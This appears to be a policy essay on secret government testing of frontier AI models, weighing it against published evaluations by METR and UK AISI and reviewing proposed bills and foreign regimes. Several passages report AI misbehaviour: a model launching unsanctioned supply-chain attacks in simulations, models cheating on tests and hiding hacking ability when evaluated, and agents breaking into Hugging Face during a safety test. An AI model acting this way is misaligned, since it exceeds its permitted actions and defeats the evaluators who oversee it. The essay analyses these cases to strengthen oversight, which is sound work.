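A calculation with invented numbers shows how secrecy changes the value of a test. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A government agency tests it with a method that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, but the reader hears nothing about the result.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test flags 160 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones, and it clears the remaining 40 dangerous and 720 safe models. The more of its warnings the agency publishes, the more its silence about a model should reassure the reader.

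| Warnings published | Dangerous models with no public warning | Safe models with no public warning | Chance that a model with no warning is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| half | 120 | 760 | 14% |
| none | 200 | 800 | 20% |

In every row, the agency knows that a model it has flagged has a two-in-three chance of being dangerous, and that a model it has cleared has about a one-in-20 chance. If it publishes none of its warnings, the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous stays at 20%, as if nobody had run the test.

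Readers may not know which row applies. If they think all three policies are equally likely, they should also arrive at about 14%. The middle row assumes that the agency withholds warnings at random. An agency that wants to exploit a flaw might withhold the most serious warnings, and then silence would be least reassuring about the worst dangers.

Secret tests can still help the public if the agency acts on them. If it kept every flagged model off the market, only 40 of the 760 models on sale would be dangerous, and customers could lower their estimate of the risk to 5% without seeing any results. If companies ignored half of its objections, the risk would be 14% again. This is a good argument for secret review, but it holds only if customers know that the agency tested a particular model and that a bad result would have kept it off the market. Customers don't know either of these things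 about the American review, because it is voluntary and its framework is unpublished.

### Hacking ability and alignment

The secret benchmark under the executive order measures hacking ability, such as whether a model can break into a network when told to. Developers also make claims about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals that its developers and users intend. An alignment test has to check whether the model would break into a network without being asked.

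GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released before GPT-6.2 Astra, is a good example. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark, and that OpenAI praised it for "respecting task boundaries". A separate evaluation, published by UK AISI on 28 September, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Nobody could have predicted this from the ExploitBench score, which would have been just as high for a model that stuck to its task.

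A low hacking score would not prove that a model was aligned either, and might not even prove that it was bad at hacking. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated. A misaligned model could therefore look safe by hiding its ability to hack.

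Developers' arguments about misalignment cover much more than hacking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims on the subject. A government hacking test could provide some evidence for one of them, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But a secret hacking benchmark would provide little evidence for two others, that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely and that the company would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

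Another limit of the government's review is that it happens shortly before release, too late to prevent harm during training or internal testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

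Tests of a model also show little about how carefully its developer runs it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that the public learned about because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. For about 11 months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. A tester with a fully protected version would have found those filters working normally.

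### Outside tests in developers' documents

Developers publish a system card with each major model that describes their tests and findings. They may also cite outside tests there, and a government's name influences customers. For four weeks in 2024, for example, readers of Anthropic's documentation knew that two governments had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not know that a jailbreak had bypassed most of its refusals.

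Anthropic's system cards from autumn 2026 are a useful comparison because they include summaries of METR's evaluations and the conditions attached to them. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

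Three weeks later, METR (2026) published a similar summary for Claude Opus 5.5. METR said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Without those disclaimers, a customer might read "METR evaluated this model before release" as a general endorsement.

A mention of classified testing can mislead readers in the same way. To interpret it, they would need to know which agency ran the test, which version of the model it tested, which dangers it tested for, and whether the developer could change the wording. The executive order's nondisclosure requirements could keep all of this secret.

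Selective citation would make the problem worse. Suppose developers never mention a government warning but cite half of their clean results. With the earlier numbers, 620 of the 1,000 models would have no government test in their system cards, and 180 of those, or 29%, would be dangerous. A missing citation should therefore raise a reader's estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to 29%, but most readers would probably not notice the omission.

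### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit based in California, has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim from February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to support much.

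METR added that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by later tests and by the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a key field. A safety claim can therefore be right even if the published case for it is poor, and only someone who can read the case can tell whether it supports the claim. METR published both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

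In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring about the more capable models that followed.

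The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples that the company had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who had carefully read everything Anthropic published would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring and had no way to discover the error.

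Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed only minor wording and did not alter their conclusions. But METR needed the company's permission, so the review was not fully independent. The reviewers also relied solely on Anthropic's own account.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, but could tell the public less about what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

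The same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. Publicly, the company said the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one.

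Both cases come from one company and concern commercial secrets, not classified ones. They probably came to light because Anthropic let outsiders read more than it published. In both, the public version was more reassuring than the unpublished one. However, this kind of access does not always lead to heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in it that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

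Readers of METR's work can at least find out that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it, but they usually can't find out whether a secret government review took place.

### UK AISI's test of December 2026

A tester can work closely with a security agency and still publish detailed results. On 1 December, UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks). According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

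UK AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find. In April, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, a small, weakly defended company network, and that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberate way in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |
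| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One run by GPT-6.2 Astra took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is very unlikely to have been luck. It might still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not represent what the public can do with the models. It also reports that there were no active defenders and that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. AISI disclosed these limitations even though critics can use them against the result, which is a good reason to take the rest of the report seriously.

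The institute said its findings supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Results from one simulated network are better evidence that a model can attack a protected target than that it can find flaws in many real systems.

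Outside confirmation matters even when a company is warning about its own product. RUSI noted that some people had dismissed Anthropic's caution over Mythos as a publicity stunt. A government institute's findings are harder to dismiss that way because the institute has nothing to sell.

UK AISI still depended on OpenAI to supply the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before the launch, but published its results about two weeks after the launch, so early customers had to rely on OpenAI's own rating. Other researchers can read the technical report, but they can't repeat the test exactly unless OpenAI gives them the same version of the model.

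The institute has also been open about its own problems. It has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests, and an October update on how it had made its testing more secure and what work remained.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also learn from a developer's employees, who know which questions to ask and which documents exist. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

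The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

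OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell what happened without seeing the messages.

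The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the case may well ask a lawyer before answering METR's next question, or decide not to answer it.

Neither account links the dismissals to the NSA or to secret government testing. But classified reviews could add to the problem. An employee who knows the results of one might have to withhold them from METR, and could be prosecuted as well as fired for revealing them. METR might then assess a model without knowing that officials had already found something wrong with it.

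### Whether secret testing only adds evidence

Defenders of secret review can reply that it adds evidence without removing any, because METR and UK AISI can still test models and the government knows more than it did before.

Some of that knowledge would be hard for outsiders to get. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds AI evaluations, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would need serious, unpublished security flaws. Each might cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them could cost up to $2 million. The NSA already collects flaws for its own operations and could use some of them in a test.

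Secrecy also helps keep a test fair. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. This is a reason to hide the questions but not the scores, just as an exam board can keep next year's paper secret and still publish this year's marks.

A secret benchmark can also go out of date without outsiders noticing. The security company Armadin said its AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". If the NSA's threshold became too easy or too hard to reach, companies might complain in private, but outside researchers could not examine the benchmark.

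The reply is right only if secret tests do not displace public ones. The June halt to CAISI's reports is the clearest sign that they might, although CAISI seems to have stopped publishing full reports on new American models well before then.

Secret government testing could also leave outside evaluators with less time. The government can have a model for up to 30 days before its first limited release, while METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Some testers told Axios they now get days where they used to get weeks, often through a single connection shared with others. A company in a hurry might cut outside testers' time further to make room for the government. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the testers' complaints have other explanations, including competition between companies and the rising cost of computing. Chan traced the problem to outside testing being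 voluntary, which means evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side".

The record from the autumn is better than critics of secret review might have expected. METR and UK AISI both published unwelcome findings about leading American models months after the review began. So far, the public seems to have lost evidence mostly from the American government's own civilian tester.

Knowing that the government reviews models in secret may also lead people to trust a model more. In the earlier example, a customer who treated the absence of a warning as a clean result would put the chance of danger at 5%, when a test with no published warnings justifies an estimate of 20%. The customer would be worse informed than someone who had never heard of the test, even though the test removed no evidence.

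### Trust abroad

Foreign customers rely on the same models but have even less influence over the American review. Most countries have neither the European Union's legal power to examine a model nor an institute like UK AISI.

RUSI argues that the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the American government's early access to new models will strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Commission had just announced a package to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK planned to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Singapore's national programme was building on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba that was the most downloaded on Hugging Face.

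This is only weak evidence that secret testing has damaged trust. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, four months before Trump signed the order. Governments also want models that work well in their own languages, and free models attract users who would never have paid for a closed one. American developers do not publish full figures on their foreign customers, so outsiders can't tell whether many have left. RUSI doubts that these projects will bring full independence.

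The shutdown probably harmed trust more than the secret benchmark did. A hospital notices at once when its model stops working, but it may never learn that an assurance about the model was unreliable. Many of Crypto AG's customers likewise kept buying its machines after a newspaper described the NSA's role.

American companies can offer foreign customers only limited reassurance. RUSI notes that Microsoft promised in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. A lawsuit would have been little help in June, because the shutdown ended after 19 days.

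Foreign governments that distrust both the company and its regulator can choose a model they can download and examine themselves. Many such models are Chinese, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek suggests that their safeguards may be weaker. But outside researchers can check those safeguards, while they cannot check the NSA's assessment of an American model.

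## Proposals for keeping state access and oversight apart

The NSA could keep testing models, but with limits on what it decides, what it does with a model under test and what it keeps secret. Excluding it altogether would waste the skills of the government's best code-breakers. Britain, the European Union and members of Congress have each tried or proposed some of these limits. Others in Washington want security agencies to get more access, and earlier.

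### A civilian tester in charge

A civilian agency could choose the tests, run them and sign the results, with the NSA advising on hacking and encryption. Congress divided the work on computer standards this way in 1987, but Trump's June order put the NSA in charge of judging frontier models. If a civilian agency led instead, the main judge of a model would no longer also be a user of it. The agency could also consider biology and deception, which the NSA's benchmark leaves out.

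NIST had formal authority over Dual EC but deferred to the NSA because it lacked expertise. Transformer reports that CAISI's staff, by contrast, are widely thought to be among the strongest technical people in Washington, and include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the June shutdown, but its results had little influence on a decision that the president's advisers were fighting over.

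To take the lead, CAISI would need much more than its current $15 million a year. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. A narrower bill would write CAISI's duties into law but raise its funding only to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It also notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

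A civilian agency can still have conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, exists to promote economic growth. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes an earlier bill that would have assigned the testing to Energy. Energy can handle secret work, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving CAISI to the Department of War would put it in the same department as the NSA.

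A civilian agency is also vulnerable to the White House, which removed CAISI's new director after four days. A fixed term for the director might not survive a legal challenge, because in *Seila Law* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of another federal agency. A legal duty to publish results might protect the agency's testing better than job security for its director would.

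### Limits inside the NSA

If the NSA continues to test models, it could separate the staff who test them from the staff who break into foreign networks. The testers would have their own managers and computers, and the second group could not use models with reduced safeguards or read the test transcripts. This would partly undo the NSA's 2016 merger of its defensive and spying arms, but it would not go as far as the full split that the President's Review Group recommended.

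A wall between operators and testers would make the testing less realistic, since people who break into networks know which tests matter. The agency could reduce this problem by letting operators join the testing team but making them wait a year or two before returning to operations. However, the NSA's director would still command both sides and decide which models were covered, and the wall would be more convincing if someone else made that decision.

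Written limits on use would fill a gap in Trump's order, which mentions "appropriate" requirements on how agencies use a model but does not specify them. The government could promise to use a model under review only to measure the model's abilities and safeguards and to protect government systems. It would also promise not to use the model against foreign networks or train other models on its answers, and to delete any copies when the review ended. An inspector could check compliance against the access logs that the unpublished framework reportedly requires.

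The NSA would give up little by making such a promise, at most a 30-day head start, because it could buy the model for operations as soon as other trusted partners got it. A president might still ignore the limit in a crisis, for example if a foreign spy service had stolen the same model. Requiring a signed exception and prompt notice to Congress would at least leave a record. Testers would also remember any new attack methods they had learned, which no rule can prevent.

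### Flaws that models find

The government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process considers flaws one at a time, which will not work if models find thousands. Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If officials from ten departments each spent an hour on every flaw, they would need 100,000 hours in total, about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

A better rule would be to tell software makers automatically about any flaws in their products found during model testing. The Equities Review Board would meet only when an agency asked to keep a flaw secret, and the existing exemption for agreements with contractors and foreign partners would not apply. Testers could then describe what a model had done without having to protect a secret operation. For flaws found this way, the rule would also prevent a repeat of EternalBlue, because the NSA could not keep a flaw secret for years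 without the other departments' consent.

Security agencies would lose the use of some valuable software flaws, though they could still look for their own. Software makers might also receive more reports than they could handle, and a long list of unrepaired flaws would be worth stealing. The clearinghouse that Trump ordered could send out reports of the most dangerous flaws first. The NSA is helping to set it up, so the same limits on use should apply there.

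When someone finds a weakness in a cipher, there is often no single maker to notify. NIST is the natural recipient of the report because it sets the standards that would have to change.

### Reviewers, publication and audit

The Skipjack reviewers' published conclusions covered only the cipher, not the whole Clipper system. A new panel of cleared outsiders should therefore list what it did and did not examine. Its members should choose some of their own tests and be free to publish a dissent. The agency could remove particular secrets from their report but not change the conclusions.

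Finding reviewers would be difficult. Six of the eleven people invited to examine Skipjack declined, and a clearance can require its holder to submit later writing for government review. The agency might also choose what the panel saw. Developers could give the panel their own lists of the models they had submitted, so that it could spot missing tests.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors that developers hire and pay would not be independent. In a coalition letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits using standards set by the government.

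Some researchers can work without the company's consent. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who study AI products. It also proposed that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office run a programme of rewards for finding safety flaws. That office buys AI from leading developers, so the programme would again put buying and testing in the same office.

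Publication by default would make all these checks more useful. Within, say, 30 days of a model's release, the government would have to publish:

- which agency tested the model, when, and in which version;
- which dangers it tested for and what it found;
- any changes the developer requested to the report;
- the reason for each redaction and the date when officials would reconsider it.

Even a one-word verdict from the agency would help, because people could then infer something from the absence of a warning. The agency could still withhold the test questions and the steps of an attack.

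Companies might stop volunteering their models for testing if they expected a bad result to be published. This is a strong objection to requiring publication while testing is voluntary, and a good reason to make testing compulsory too. Criminals might also learn from published results which model is best at hacking, but developers often reveal this already in their own announcements.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could check the published summaries against the secret results. They could also read the access logs and look for uses that the written limits forbid. This would take little work compared with repeating the tests, but it would usually catch problems only after they had happened. It would also depend on the inspectors general being independent, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

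Congress can also demand classified evidence. The Senate did so in 1978 when it investigated the Data Encryption Standard (DES), but its public summary left out the NSA's request for a 48-bit key. Congressional audits would be more reassuring if the committee responsible had to publish its disagreements with the agency as well as its conclusions.

### The three bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, but the table uses the July text for details that later summaries leave out.

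| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test | licensed private verifiers | independent verifiers | government evaluators inside companies |
| Who could block a release | the commerce secretary, by emergency order | the government, by refusing approval | the commerce secretary |
| Disclosure | assessment reports, with sensitive parts removed | reports from independent monitors, as its sponsor proposed in September | safety frameworks and incident reports |

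The original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation and require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The annual report is a useful safeguard, since a verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to please developers.

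The July text required public reports, but according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), developers could keep sensitive material confidential as long as they gave the regulator an unredacted copy. The public could not use freedom-of-information requests to obtain the assessment reports and supporting material held by the regulator. Outsiders would therefore need someone else, such as the GAO, to check whether a redaction had hidden a warning.

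The choice between private and government testers is partly about capacity. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, defended the private verifiers in the bill's earlier draft, arguing that the necessary tests did not yet exist. Several firms might develop better methods than one small agency, but they would need expertise that CAISI, METR and the developers are already competing for.

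Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. His bill would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A published law would be better than private requests, but officials could still use a licence to pressure a company they disliked.

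The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which would catch dangers that the current review misses because it comes too late. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grew and require human oversight of AI research.

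The bill's sponsors promise an "outside set of eyes", as Republican co-sponsor Celeste Maloy puts it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The embedded evaluators would work for the government, which is also a major customer. They would have some of the deepest privileged access in the industry, so the rules on what they could pass to the NSA would matter as much as the rules on what they could test.

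Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, so for more than a year the government could stop a model before most of the new safeguards applied.

A Commerce regulator would not automatically replace the NSA's secret test. Unless Congress or the president dealt with the June order, a developer could face a public civilian process and a classified one for the same model.

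### Britain and the European Union

Britain's lead tester of AI models, UK AISI, is already a civilian body with close links to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The government set it up within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than GCHQ. The institute works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, and a former GCHQ official became its interim director in 2025. Transformer reports that UK AISI receives nearly $90 million a year, almost six times CAISI's funding, and has more than three times as many staff. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

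UK AISI publishes research, some model results and accounts of its own mistakes. It does not always publish the detailed reports it gives developers about weaknesses in their safeguards, and it has kept some biology findings private. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

However, Britain's arrangement relies on goodwill. UK AISI cannot force a company to provide a model, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed. Because the institute has links with GCHQ, outsiders must also trust the government not to use what testers learn for spying. A published rule on what the institute may share with GCHQ would make that easier to check.

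The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can first demand documents. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Article 92 lets it request access to the model through the company's service or by other technical means, including source code.

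The Commission can then require a company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to €15 million or, if the company's worldwide annual turnover exceeds €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover. A developer therefore faces little legal risk if it refuses UK AISI, but refusing the Commission could be very expensive.

The Commission does not run a signals intelligence agency, so it lacks the NSA's interest in exploiting what it finds. But it promotes European AI, so American companies have some reason to question its neutrality. The Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information, so an evaluation need not lead to a full public report. It also does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could examine a company's commercial model but not supervise how a spy agency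 used a version made only for that agency.

### More access for security agencies

Some proposals would give the NSA more access on the grounds that it sees models too late. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of publicly available ones. Trump's order focuses on models that a company plans to release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without the government knowing. The government also knew little about Safe Superintelligence, a developer that had never released a model.

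As a remedy, the institute suggests that officials extend the voluntary review to internal models, require companies to hand over their strongest internal models, or have companies report regularly on what those models can do. Under the first two options, the government would get access to a model as soon as it matched or surpassed the best one otherwise available within the company.

Safety researchers have good reason to share the America First Policy Institute's concern, because a misaligned model can do damage during training. But the institute also calls advanced hacking models "must-haves" for national security agencies. Early access would let the NSA use these models as well as evaluate them, and two more months would greatly increase its advantage over outside testers.

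Regular reporting would give the government most of the warning it would get from access to the models, without companies having to hand them over. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests using the Defense Production Act to conduct a confidential quarterly survey of frontier companies that covers their internal models. A civilian agency could run the survey and ask the NSA for help when a result looked alarming. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, under which companies would tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. Officials would have to trust a company's own measurements in these reports, so they would need a right to test some of them.

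An intelligence-led testing centre, like the one the national cyber director proposed in the spring, would combine secret knowledge with technical skill. It could compare a model's attacks with those of foreign spies without moving classified material to a civilian agency. A single organisation would also be clearly responsible for any missed danger. But the officials overseeing the centre would be the same ones who wanted its models for intelligence work, and its reports would probably be secret by default. Foreign governments would therefore have little reason to trust its findings.

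*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a compromise in which civilian, defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set a public scale of AI hazards and the safeguards required at each level, much as biosafety levels do for laboratories. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. Intelligence officers could use what they know to help set the levels without controlling every verdict. They might still press for a level that suited their operations, so each agency's objections should be on record.

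### Free-speech limits

The First Amendment makes it hard for the American government to stop people publishing. When officials tried to block publication of the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court said there was a heavy presumption against any such restraint. Justice Department lawyers gave similar advice about cryptography in 1978.

Courts have been less certain how far the First Amendment protects software, which expresses ideas but also does things. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules that stopped him publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because the rules gave officials too much discretion, without deadlines or adequate court review. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that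 the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may have more room to regulate what the code does.

A licence based on a model's ability to break into networks therefore has a better chance in court than one based on the opinions the model expresses. Published criteria, a deadline and a prompt appeal to a judge would improve its chances further. The June order offers neither published criteria nor an appeal. The government can defend these omissions more easily while the review is voluntary, but a company could argue that threats had made it compulsory.

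Research papers would be harder to restrict than models. President Obama's 2009 order on classification applied only to information that the government owned, produced or controlled. It also barred officials from classifying basic scientific research that was not clearly related to national security. If a mathematician at a private company found a weakness in a cipher without using government money or secrets, it is not obvious that the order would let officials classify the finding.

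The NSA's reported plan to require clearances could avoid part of this problem. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. Cryptographers who signed similar agreements would find it much harder to claim a right to publish. But Snepp had chosen to work for the CIA, and a court might treat an agreement differently if the government made private researchers sign it to continue their own work.

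Free-speech law can also limit mandatory disclosure. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer might challenge compulsory safety reports on similar grounds. A law that required test scores and facts about incidents would be easier to defend than one that made companies give opinions on disputed subjects. A government agency could avoid most of the problem by publishing its own test results.
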